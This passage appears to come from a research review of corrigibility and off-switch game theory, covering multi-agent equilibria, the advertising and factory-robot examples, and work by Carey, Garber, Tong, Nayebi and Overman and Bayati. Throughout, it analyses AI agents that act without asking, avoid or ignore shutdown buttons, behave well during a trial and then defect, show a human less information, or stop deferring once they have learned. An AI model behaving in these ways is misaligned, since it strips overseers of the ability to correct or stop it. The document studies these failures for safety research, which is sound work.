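Agrawal and colleagues explain the result by saying that each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money. If an agent asks, the manager can run only the other campaign, and the agent can prevent this by launching. Half of each agent's marginal contribution does come from taking budget away from the other campaign.

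Pessimism is only part of the explanation. Even if agent 1 expected the other campaign to break even, it would launch without asking, because its own contribution would have a mean of 0.192, still above the limit of 0.16. This happens because sharing the budget reduces what is at stake in its decision. When an agent's stake falls to 40%, the mean also falls to 40%, but the variance and the limit fall to 16%. In the model, a softmax human makes more mistakes when less is at stake, so her advice is less useful on a small share of a budget. Agent 2 has a larger share and would ask in this situation, because its mean of 0.288 is below its limit of 0.36.

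Even by their own estimates, the agents do worse by acting alone. They expect −0.10 and 0.10 in equilibrium, but would expect 0.39 and 0.40 if both asked. The firm can lose too. Suppose the truth is halfway between the agents' opinions, so that each campaign's value has mean 0 and spread 1. Launching both campaigns is then worth 0 on average, while letting the manager decide about both would be worth about 0.3.

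A more reliable manager, meaning one with a lower β, could remove the problem. Each agent would ask on its own when β is at most 1.04. But both agents launching remains an equilibrium until β falls to 0.625, and agent 1 wants to ask about launching alongside agent 2 only when β is 0.42 or less. For a decision with 1 at stake, the manager is right 73% of the time at β = 1, 83% at 0.625 and 92% at 0.42. A firm that tests the agents separately could therefore choose a manager who is not reliable enough for the pair.

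### How often does the guarantee fail?

Agrawal and colleagues state a general negative theorem that for some composition functions and beliefs, each agent is individually corrigible, yet both asking is not the only equilibrium. Taken literally, this is weaker than saying that the group is incorrigible, since a harmless tie would also satisfy the theorem. The advertising example shows that the group can be incorrigible.

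In a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues call such failures "not knife-edge, but the norm". They report checking weighted sums, maxima, minima and other composition functions, and promise the plots for an extended version. The conference paper has diagrams only for the additive rule and the 40/60 split. An earlier online version includes proofs omitted from the conference paper, but its diagrams cover the same two rules.

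The claim could mean that almost every rule other than addition produces a failure for some beliefs. The marginal contribution principle makes this plausible, because unless z behaves just like u₁, some beliefs will be within the limit for one but not the other.

It could also mean that failures are frequent for a given rule, but the evidence for this is weaker. With the constant c and σ = β = 1, an individually corrigible agent has a mean between −0.5 and 0.5. If the other agent acts, the first agent stops asking in a fraction of that range equal to the size of c. This is 15% in the example above and would be 1% if c were 0.01.

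Suppose that, under the advertising rule, the agents hold mirrored beliefs, so that each has one expectation for its own campaign and another for its rival's. Both launching is an equilibrium when each agent's expectation for its own campaign is at least 0.6 higher than its expectation for its rival's. This is true of 8% of the combinations in which both expectations lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Other failures bring the total above 8%. The diagram for mirrored beliefs includes regions where one agent asks while the other acts or switches itself off.

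In the remaining diagram, each agent expects the same from both campaigns. No equilibrium there has an agent launching without permission, and the only failures are agents switching themselves off. This fits the principle, because 0.4(u₁ − u₂) then has a mean of zero, and an agent with no leaning always asks. When agents switch themselves off, the manager loses the chance to run a good campaign, but that is much less serious than losing the ability to stop a bad one.

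Agrawal and colleagues also call the additive result knife-edge, since the smallest departure from addition breaks the general guarantee. But for a particular pair of agents, if asking is strictly better than every alternative when values are additive, it stays better after a small enough change in the payoffs. The agents at risk are those already close to their limit, as both advertising agents are at 0.48.

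The failure does not depend on the softmax rule either. Suppose the manager is p-rational, meaning that she chooses correctly between two options with the same probability whatever is at stake. Each advertising agent would then ask on its own if she is right more than 77% of the time. If the other agent launches, it asks only if she is right more than 85% of the time. At accuracies between 77% and 85%, both agents launching is again an equilibrium.

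El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues described similar failures in 2017, in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a different kind of model in which agents learn from experience and humans sometimes interrupt them. Agrawal and colleagues, however, write that they know of only one previous study of the multi-agent question, the one by Dable-Heath and colleagues. In the 2017 paper's example, Adam rides in a self-driving car ahead of Bob's and often takes control to brake, but not when Bob's car is too close, for fear of a collision. Since braking slows both cars down, Bob's car learns to follow closely. Adam's car still obeys him, but he is now afraid to use the brake. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that giving each car a learning method that is safe to interrupt in isolation would not prevent this.

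### What would make both agents ask

Agrawal and colleagues propose several remedies without working them out. The advertising example is small enough to try them on.

One proposal is to design the system so that values approximately add up. The firm could give each campaign its own budget, so that launching one takes nothing from the other. Each agent's marginal contribution would then be the value of its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and both would ask. But asking would be only slightly better for them than launching, and if running both campaigns brought in an extra 0.03, both launching would be an equilibrium again.

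Another proposal is a reward that makes each agent consider its effect on the other's results. That wouldn't help here, because each agent already receives the firm's entire payoff. The agents disagree about which campaign is in fact better, and dividing the profit differently wouldn't resolve that.

A bonus of 0.1 for asking would make it the best move for both agents, whatever the other does. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 loses about 0.09 by asking instead of launching, and in the reverse case agent 2 loses about 0.07. But with the bonus, the agents' goals would no longer quite match the firm's. They would also ask about trivial decisions and ones on which their own judgment is better than the manager's. The fixed penalty for asking that would stop a network defender from doing so would counteract the bonus.

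Changing the order of moves can help without any payment. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that an agent that moves first could show that it is willing to ask. Suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's move before choosing its own, and the manager decides after both have moved. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 launches too, and agent 1's expected payoff is −0.10. If agent 1 asks, agent 2 narrowly prefers to ask as well, and agent 1's expected payoff is 0.39. So agent 1 asks, and both are supervised.

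The order matters, however. If agent 2 goes first and asks, agent 1 launches, because it expects 0.41 from doing so rather than 0.39. That leaves agent 2 with an expected payoff of only 0.03. Agent 2 would get 0.10 by launching at once, so it does, and both campaigns go ahead without the manager. A designer would need to know the payoff table to decide which agent should move first.

The agents could also talk to each other. In the model, each knows that the other has a low opinion of its campaign but doesn't treat this as a reason for doubt. If they instead agreed on the midpoint of their opinions, with the same spread, each would expect 0 from both campaigns, and asking would be best for each, whatever the other did. Agrawal and colleagues warn that communication needs careful design to prevent misrepresentation. The advertising agents would have a motive to misrepresent their opinions,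 since each thinks the firm would gain if the other were less confident.

Most of the analysis covers only two agents. In their earlier version, Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether adding agents makes failures worse or coordination easier. Shared budgets give some reason to expect worse failures. Suppose an agent controls a fraction α of a budget, and the rest is certain to break even. The agent asks a softmax human only if its expected value is within ασ²/(2β) of zero. With σ = β = 1, an agent with the entire budget asks if its expected value is within 0.5 of zero, while an agent with a tenth of the budget asks only if it is within 0.05. Splitting one large decision into many small ones could therefore lead agents to ask a human very few questions, even if their beliefs don't change. This wouldn't happen if the human judged small decisions as accurately as large ones.

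### More than one human

The marketing manager has authority over both campaigns. When both agents ask her, she compares all four outcomes and picks one, so she coordinates the agents as well as correcting them. Agrawal and colleagues expect harder problems when the agents answer to different people.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies the case where each human, or principal, has her own agent. It separates failures of control, in which an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents work badly together. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coastal road, worth 2. If both take the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coastal road.

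The motorway is the dominant choice. If the other car takes the motorway, a car gets 3 on the motorway instead of 2 on the coast, and if the other takes the coast, it gets 6 instead of 0. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they split up.

Suppose the passengers want the same things as their cars and each car asks its own passenger. Each passenger chooses the motorway for the same reason the car would have, so the result is still 3 each. Asking has gained them nothing, even though both cars are fully under control. A single supervisor in charge of both cars could have sent them by different roads. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals' loss in such games can be arbitrarily large in the only equilibrium, even if every agent shares its principal's aims and pursues them perfectly.

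A single agent with several principals has a different problem, because the principals may not answer honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that tries to maximise the total payoff of several people with different wishes. These people can gain by misleading the agent about what they want, and it then learns less from what they do.

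They examine how far people are discouraged from such pretence when their own poor choices would leave them worse off. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, lets the humans work for themselves before the agent helps. If they earn a large enough share of the total this way, their work reveals their preferences, because they would lose too much by pretending to want something else. An agent that only asks for instructions lacks this safeguard, since a human loses nothing directly by giving a misleading answer.

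Conflicting principals are common in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it, its operator and its user may all have a claim on its behaviour. The survey treats whose interests come first as partly a governance choice that technical methods can't settle. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions. In the games with one human, an agent only has to decide whether to ask, but when there are several humans, someone also has to decide whose answer counts.

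## What if the human errs, or knows less than the agents?

Whether an agent asks depends on how often it expects the human to choose wrongly. The two main papers on multi-agent corrigibility model these mistakes differently. Dable-Heath and colleagues use a p-rational human, who is right with the same probability regardless of the stakes, while Agrawal and colleagues use a softmax human, who is right more often when the stakes are higher.

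Suppose every payoff in a game becomes five times as large. With a p-rational human, asking and acting both become worth five times as much, so the agent's choice stays the same. A softmax human becomes more reliable. With β = 1, she picks the worse of two options 27% of the time when they differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. (Counting in cents instead of dollars has no such effect, because we would have to convert β as well.)

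The difference is large for the factory robots with a shared aim. As before, r is the probability they assign to the table in which robot 1 should take material A and robot 2 should take B.

| Human | Both robots ask if r is between | With payoffs five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Right 73% of the time at any stakes | 0.42 and 0.58 | 0.42 and 0.58 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.003 and 0.997 |

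Both humans are right 73% of the time when the payoffs differ by 1. But the robots' worst mistakes lower the payoff by 2, and the softmax human makes those only 12% of the time, so the robots lose less by asking her.

The choice of human model can also reverse a conclusion. In the network example, when a missed attack was 1,000 times as bad as a needless outage, the defender isolated the server without asking unless a p-rational human was right more than 98% of the time. A softmax human with β = 1 would practically never miss such an attack and would prevent 73% of the needless outages. The defender would then ask her, because asking would gain it about 0.69 over isolating the server. The defender is least willing to ask a p-rational human when a mistake would be catastrophic, which is when a softmax human's advice is most reliable.

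Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the softmax human as someone who occasionally errs in "unimportant" situations. That fits a manager who pays little attention to small sums. It fits less well when an analyst misses an attack because the attacker disguised it, since greater damage doesn't make the disguise easier to see through.

The guarantee for additive values and the failure in the advertising example hold under both models of the human. The softmax model is the only one in which a small share of a budget discourages an agent from asking for supervision.

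### Which mistakes the human makes

Several papers relax the assumptions about what the human knows, what the agent believes about her, and how she errs, but all of them prove their results for a single agent.

Both error models are special cases of the one in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, where the probability that the human is rational or anti-rational can depend on the payoff. The anti-rational type is a mathematical device and doesn't imply that the human wants to do harm. The paper attributes real mistakes to causes such as inconsistent preferences or too little time, as when stocks are traded within milliseconds.

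Two of the model's five statistics are how reliably the human judges good actions and how reliably she judges bad ones. Her overall accuracy can be a poor substitute for them. In the example of the program that is 90% sure it can safely delete some files, deleting without asking has an expected value of −1.1 because a mistake has a value of −20.

| Supervisor | Right about good deletions | Right about bad deletions | Right overall | Value of asking |
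|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everything | 99% | 30% | 92% | −0.51 |
| Rejects almost everything | 30% | 99% | 37% | 0.25 |

The program should ask the supervisor who is right only 37% of the time, because she stops nearly all of the serious mistakes. If its supervisor is the one who is right 92% of the time, the program does best to switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. A company that chose between them on overall accuracy alone would therefore choose the wrong person.

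### When the agent is wrong about the human

The five statistics are the agent's own beliefs and may be wrong. An agent that underestimates the human's reliability acts when it should ask, while one that overestimates it asks when its own judgment is better. *The Veto Variable* therefore argues for deference only when an agent's uncertainty is well founded and it correctly models the human as the source of its objective.

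*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) examines what happens when the agent has a wrong model of what the human wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent shares a human's payoff and learns that payoff from her behaviour. Carey's agent receives a recommendation at every step and then decides whether to follow it. In the off-switch game, an agent hands over the decision when it asks, so it has no opportunity to disobey.

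The agent in Carey's example can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one whose value depends on θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and known only to the human. The risky option's true value is 2 − 52θ, so it is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The programmers meant to give the agent this formula, but there is a 10% chance that they made a sign error and gave it 2 + 52θ instead. The agent uses the human's recommendations to work out θ.

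A faulty agent expects at least 2 from the risky option, whatever θ is. The human's recommendations only give it information about θ, so they can't change its choice. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and θ = 1. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected payoff, so the total is about −1.05 even with the best possible outcomes in all other cases.

Carey then added a shutdown button and asked, for each of several designs, whether any strategy gives the human a positive expected payoff:

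| Design | What a faulty agent does | Can the human expect a positive payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may ignore the button | ignores it | no |
| The agent must obey the button | shuts down when told | yes, 0.9 |
| It must obey, but can avoid the button | avoids it | no |
| It also gets a reward of 100 for shutting down | shuts down | no, the payoff is 0 |
| The reward equals what it would otherwise expect, and avoiding the button costs 0.01 | lets the human press it | yes, 0.9 |
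| The reward is the same, but avoiding the button gains 0.01 | avoids it | no |

The human gets 0.9 by recommending the safe option and shutting down any agent that takes the risky path. The reward of 100 fails because an agent with the correct formula also pursues it and never does any work. In the last two designs, the result depends on a hundredth of a unit. Carey notes that an agent might well gain slightly by avoiding the button, for instance by using the button's parts or computing power for something else.

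The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't rule out these failures, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's payoff are correct. An agent that doubted its own formula would behave better. Suppose the faulty agent assigns a 10% probability to a sign error and expects the human to recommend the wrong option once in 200 times. If she recommends the safe option, the agent should assign a 91% probability to the risky option being worth −50, and it would take her advice. But the designers would have to anticipate this error. Carey argues that a designer would need to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally infeasible.

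Testing the agent first can also fail. In one proposal, the agent follows the human's instructions for a trial period and acts independently afterwards only if it predicted them accurately. Carey imagines an agent that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, the human always chooses the good action, so the agent's predictions appear perfect, but afterwards the agent always takes the bad one.

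Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system was feasible within CIRL but didn't construct one.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows the true payoff and the agent doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each of them private information. Even though they share a payoff and the human is perfectly rational, the agent sometimes does better by not asking her.

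In their main example, an agent has written code to delete files from a human's computer. The human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether it has written legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

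If the agent always asks, the human can judge only by her version. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. This plan is worth 1 on average. The agent can instead run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code. The human answers as before, but she and the agent now also get the +3 for legacy code on version 1.0. This raises the average to 1.75, which is the best they can do without talking.

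If the agent could tell the human which code it had written, she could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. The agent could then ask every time without loss. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always asking is optimal if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't. If the human knows nothing useful that the agent doesn't, never asking is optimal.

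Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent ask less. In a second example, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version, the best plan, worth 1, is for the agent to always ask and for her to agree only on version 2.0. If she sees the full version number, always asking is worth 1.17, but it is better for the agent to run code A without asking, which is worth 1.33. The human then knows that any question is about code B, so she can refuse only on version 1.0, which blocks only the loss of 5.

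In this plan, the human learns from the question which type of code the agent has. She would lose that information if the agent asked about both types. Giving the agent less information, or letting it send more messages, can also make it ask less. In the full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, allowing one extra message changes the agent's best plan from always asking to asking with an arbitrarily low probability. But allowing more messages never reduces the payoff under the best plan.

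The best plan requires the human to know when the agent asks and to draw the right conclusions from its asking. Finding such a plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who ignores what a question reveals and judges only by her own information. Giving this human more information can still make the agent ask her less, and now it can also lower the payoff. An agent that could choose what she sees might therefore have an incentive to show her less.

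If the payoffs include everything the human cares about, an agent that acts without asking in these examples does what the human would want. Garber and colleagues are more concerned about payoffs that leave something out, because the agent would then avoid correction to maximise an incomplete goal. They leave open how often their examples resemble real situations.

### When the agent knows about a danger

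An agent may also know that its action is dangerous and still have no reason to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the human operator can't read them. She knows how much she values speed and safety, but the robot doesn't know this.

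If the shelf is sound, the grasp is worth +430 to her on average. If the shelf is damaged, the load will probably fall, and the grasp is worth −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

Suppose the robot detects damage. It can go ahead or ask, and asking reduces the payoff by 100. If the operator doesn't treat the question as a warning, she still expects a payoff of +49 and lets the robot continue. The robot anticipates this, so it goes ahead without asking and brings down the load. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of damage was above 34% (430/1,270).

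The failure disappears if both know that the robot asks only when it detects damage. The operator then stops the grasp whenever it asks. The robot isn't sure that she would mind the damage, but asking is worthwhile if it thinks the probability is more than 100/840, or 12%. At Tong's figure of 50%, this arrangement is worth 96 more per grasp than never asking:

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

The chance of damage affects how much they gain but not whether the robot should ask, because the operator learns from the question that the shelf is damaged.

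In the original off-switch game, the agent asks because it is uncertain and the human knows more. Tong's robot should ask because it knows more than the human, but it has to be selective. If it asked about every grasp, the operator would learn nothing from its questions and would again expect +49. So a bonus for asking, like the one that would have made the advertising agents ask every time, could make the operator less likely to stop a dangerous action.

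The example also depends on the robot having only two moves, while the agent in the off-switch game can switch itself off. If Tong's robot could cancel the grasp, it would do so when it detected damage, unless an operator who didn't mind the damage would gain more than 840 from the grasp. The problem is most relevant to systems that can't withdraw an action they have proposed.

Tong also considers a repeated version, in which the operator learns from accidents. In the warehouse example, she knows at once that the shelf is damaged if the load falls. If the grasp is uneventful but leaves the load unstable, she raises her estimate of the probability of damage from 30% to 46%, because this outcome is twice as likely with a damaged shelf. Whatever happens, she is ready to intervene after one dangerous grasp, but the average loss from that grasp is 840.

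Learning takes longer when the evidence is weaker. Suppose η is the average information from one grasp, L is the distance from her present belief to the point at which she would intervene, and M is the most that a single observation can shift her belief, all three measured in log-odds. The expected number of grasps she needs is then between L/η and (L + M)/η. For example, if accidents followed 20% of dangerous grasps and 10% of safe ones, and her threshold stayed at 34%, she would need between 4 and 20 grasps on average.

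The robot can speed this up by asking even though the operator will ignore its first question. If she knows that it asks only about damaged shelves, and takes this into account from the next round, she will stop the following grasp. Tong shows that if the robot's probability that she minds the damage is above 12% divided by γ, where γ is the value of the next round relative to the present one, this policy is better than never asking. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. Tong hasn't compared this policy with letting the operator learn from accidents.

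### Ranking deference above the task

In all these models, the agent asks only when it expects asking to produce a better result. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent a separate reason to ask by rewarding asking itself. The agent's payoff is a weighted sum of five scores. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward asking, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing the task well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for payoffs in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

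Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are 7 for asking, 5 for keeping the switch available, 4 for truth, 3 for side effects and 1 for the task. The agent scores +1 for asking and −1 for acting or switching itself off, so asking adds 14 to its payoff relative to either alternative. By acting, it could gain at most 8 from the truth score, 3 from the side-effect score and 2 from the task score, a total of 13. Asking leaves the switch available, so the switch score can't favour acting. The agent therefore asks, regardless of what it believes about the action or the human.

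Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, an agent that maximises this payoff in a single round always asks, keeps the switch available and tells the truth. The proof holds for any division of information between the agent and the human, and for any p-rational human. A sign error in the task score, like the one in Carey's example, couldn't stop the agent from asking as long as the score stayed within its limits and the other scores were correct.

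In Garber and colleagues' file example, an agent with these priorities would ask about legacy code as well. If it couldn't say anything else, this would reduce the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. But Nayebi's agent can send messages, so it could truthfully report which code it had written, and the task score would give it a reason to do so. The agent and the human would then reach the maximum of 2, with the human still deciding every case.

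The guarantee covers the agent's behavior, not the outcome. It holds even at p = 0, so a self-driving car with these priorities would let the toddler in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example switch it off. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can be harmful on average, and that an agent can be beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever she expects that to be better, and that shutting down does no harm on average. The model also includes no penalty for asking, so the agent asks before every action, however trivial.

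In practice, designers would have to train a system to estimate the five scores. For a single round, Nayebi gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is proportional to the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. Larger gaps between the weights make the bound tighter.

The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. The theorem in the workshop version, published in 2026, requires each of three safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows with γ. The smallest margin is less than the weight on side effects, α₄, while the quantity is more than 9α₄γ/(1 − γ). The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, meaning that the agent values the next round less than a tenth as much as the present one. Even then, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds contains a factor of more than a billion, so it is useful only if the errors are tiny.

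The theorem's guarantee of a benefit over several rounds is even weaker. Nayebi notes that it requires the average task value of every safe round to be at least the maximum for a single round. No round can exceed that maximum, so every safe round would have to reach it, and the formula would then allow no error.

Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever become incorrigible after someone has tampered with it, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The workshop paper says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. The proposal leaves designers with less to get right than an approach based on uncertainty does, but they still have to teach the system reliably what counts as asking, deceiving or interfering with the switch.

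### Adding a second agent

Nayebi's agent can create sub-agents with the same priorities, but none of these papers models two agents that choose in response to each other. Any claim about how a second agent would affect the results is therefore an inference.

Agents with Nayebi's priorities would probably still ask. Each agent's score for asking depends only on its own move, so in the advertising example both would ask the manager, whatever they believed about each other's campaigns. Frequent questions would probably become a bigger problem, because two agents that ask before every action make twice as many demands on the same person. If she makes more mistakes when she is busy, each agent's questions make the other's less useful.

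Errors like the one in Carey's example would also become harder to contain. If each of two independently built agents has a 10% chance of a sign error, there is a 19% chance that at least one is faulty. With two copies of the same program, the chance would stay at 10%, but they would always fail together, so neither could check the other.

A second agent could also make warnings less credible. Suppose two of Tong's robots share an operator, each shelf has a 10% chance of damage, and the operator can't tell which robot sent a question. One robot asks only about damaged shelves, while the other asks about every grasp. If they make equally many grasps, only 18% of the questions concern damaged shelves. This is below the 34% at which she would intervene, so she ignores the careful robot's warnings too. Identifying the sender of each question would solve this problem.

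The plans of Garber and colleagues would be harder to extend to two agents. To understand one agent's questions, the human has to know in which situations it asks them. With two agents, she would have to know this about both, and the meaning of one agent's question could depend on whether the other had also asked. Each agent would also have to predict how she would interpret both agents' choices together. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even with one agent.

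## What happens when the agents learn and the game repeats?

The factory robots ask for supervision because they don't know which payoff table is true. If they do the same job every day, they will gradually learn this from the human's answers. Dable-Heath and colleagues conjecture that two learning agents will converge on the human's true preferences and then stop asking, since agents that know the game gain nothing from a supervisor who sometimes errs. A pair of agents could start inside the corrigible region and leave it as they learn.

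Designers could prevent this by not letting the agents learn, but Dable-Heath and colleagues think that would waste much of the agents' value. They compare a machine that makes good enough coffee for everybody with one that makes the best coffee for its owner. They also outline a test of the conjecture. The agents start with a Dirichlet prior (a spread of belief over how probable each possible game is) and update it after each imperfect human choice. They did not run the test, but the case of two robots and two tables is small enough to work out by hand.

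### How two robots stop asking

Suppose the robots think tables AB and BA are equally likely and the human is right 90% of the time. Both robots ask, and she sends robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B. This is the best arrangement in table AB and the worst in table BA, so her answer is nine times as likely if table AB is true. The robots' belief in table AB, r, rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In general, one such answer from a human who is right with probability p moves r from 0.5 to p.

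| Answers so far | Belief in table AB, r | Robot 1 asks if p is above | Robot 2 asks if p is above | With p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | both ask |
| one for AB | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.82 | only robot 2 asks |
| two for AB | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.976 | neither asks |

Robot 1 stops asking after one answer. Its limit, 2r/(1 + r), becomes 2p/(1 + p), which is larger than p for every p below 1, so no fallible human is reliable enough for it to ask again. Robot 2 keeps asking because it loses only 1 from a human mistake in table AB, half of what robot 1 loses. A second answer in favour of AB stops robot 2 as well, for every p above two thirds, the threshold above which both robots ask at the start. If the second answer contradicts the first, r returns to 0.5 and both robots ask again.

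With p = 0.9, the robots take 2.4 days on average to stop asking, and they settle on the right arrangement 98.8% of the time. They then expect an output of 3.96 a day, compared with 3.7 if both kept asking. In the other 1.2% of cases they settle on the worst arrangement and produce 1 a day. They never discover the mistake, because they no longer ask. (This assumes that they see each other's answers but not the output, which would reveal the true table after one day.)

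An agent that stops asking is not necessarily worse for the human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. The paper also studied robots that misjudge how rational she is. If the factory robots overestimate her rationality, believing that she is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, they settle on the worst arrangement 31% of the time, while remaining 98.8% sure that it is the best.

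AI safety researchers call the general problem fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from a human, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer to her. This may be harmless if the agent has learned the right aims, and a comment in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes such a system as "aligned but not corrigible". But designers want corrigibility mainly as protection against learning that goes wrong, and an agent that is certain of the wrong aims will be just as unwilling to ask for supervision.

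### What would keep them asking

The robots in this example consider only the current day's output. A robot that plans ahead has a further reason to ask, because an answer can improve its later decisions. After two answers in favour of AB, robot 2 expects to lose about 0.08 that day by asking once more. But the answer might help it discover that the robots have settled on the wrong arrangement, which would otherwise lose them 3 every day. Asking again is worthwhile if the job has at least five days left, including the current one. Each further answer in favour of AB divides the odds of a mistake by nine, while the immediate loss from asking stays close to 0.1, so even robots that plan ahead stop asking after a few more answers unless the job is very long.

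Planning ahead gives robot 1 no reason to ask while robot 2 is still asking, because the human's choice gives the same evidence about the tables whether it covers one robot or both. When agents can see each other's answers, each can rely on another to ask.

The robots also stop quickly because the table is the same every day. A Dirichlet prior suits a different situation, in which Nature draws a new table each day and the agents learn how often each one comes up. If both tables come up equally often, the robots learn this and keep asking indefinitely. Even if table AB comes up every day, they learn more slowly, because each answer is direct evidence about only one day. If they start by treating every frequency as equally likely, robot 1 stops after five answers in favour of AB instead of one, and robot 2 after twenty instead of two. In the test that Dable-Heath and colleagues propose, agents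 could therefore keep asking for much longer than the conjecture might suggest.

Robots that believe the human's wishes can change also start asking again. Suppose the robots have stopped asking at r = 0.988 but think there is a 1% chance each day that the best arrangement has switched. Their confidence declines a little every day, and after five days it is low enough for robot 2 to ask again.

Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest regularisation as a possible remedy, meaning a constraint on how far the agents can move from their initial configuration. With p = 0.9, both robots keep asking if their belief in table AB stays between 18% and 82%. A designer could impose those limits, but once the evidence supports a belief of 98.8%, they reduce expected output by about 0.26 a day. The robots would also be acting on a belief they had good evidence to reject.

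An agent that has learned the payoffs still has reason to ask for supervision if the human always has something new to tell it. The network defender that knew it was playing the battle of the sexes still gained by asking, because the human had seen the adversary's move. The conjecture applies most clearly to a stable job in which the human's only advantage is that she knows what she wants.

### One agent and one overseer

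Another approach makes asking depend on the situation instead of on doubt about the human's goals. In *The Oversight Game*, which Overman and Bayati presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, an agent learns from rewards when to ask. The game has one agent and one overseer, so its results don't directly cover several agents that share a human.

The agent starts with a fixed, already trained policy that proposes an action in every situation. The agent then chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask, and at the same time the overseer chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

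| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | proposal goes ahead | proposal goes ahead |
| Agent asks | proposal goes ahead | overseer can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The overseer can't stop an agent that acts. Overman and Bayati chose this rule deliberately, to isolate the agent's incentive to ask.

The game repeats as a Markov game, in which the players' moves determine both their immediate rewards and the next situation, or state. A player's value is the sum of its expected rewards, with each round weighted γ times as much as the one before. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if a single function Φ, the potential, tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes its policy and the others keep theirs,

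change in that player's value = change in Φ.

Each player's value is then Φ plus a private term that the player's own policy can't affect. But the agent's policy can affect the human's private term. The ask-burden condition requires that this term not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting in some state, so the human gets no benefit from being asked apart from any effect on Φ.

By Theorem 1, under these two conditions, if the agent doesn't lose by switching from asking to acting in one state, the human doesn't lose either. This is because the agent's gain equals the rise in Φ, and the human receives the same rise while her private term does not fall. If her private term can fall, she can lose even when the agent gains. For example, suppose the agent gains 2 by acting, but the human's private term falls by 3 because the questions had kept her informed about the work. She then loses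 1 overall.

The theorem also means that if the human would lose from the agent acting, the agent would lose too. It therefore rules out the agent asking too little in any single state, but it doesn't rule out asking too much. An agent that loses nothing by asking might ask many questions that the human would rather not answer.

The theorem depends heavily on its conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem obvious, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. They also describe a protocol with different rewards, in which the human can only allow an action or shut the agent down. This protocol requires that going ahead is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. That excludes agents that overvalue their own plans, which are the agents that most need an off switch.

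If the rewards are shared except for private amounts of at most κ per round, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches to acting. This bound can be very weak. For example, it is 200 when κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

### A safe equilibrium and an unsafe one

Theorem 2 assumes that the players share a reward with separate penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing, and that at least one joint policy is certain to avoid unsafe actions. Among such policies, the one with the lowest expected penalty for asking and overseeing is an equilibrium, provided the players consider only policy changes that are also certain to avoid unsafe actions.

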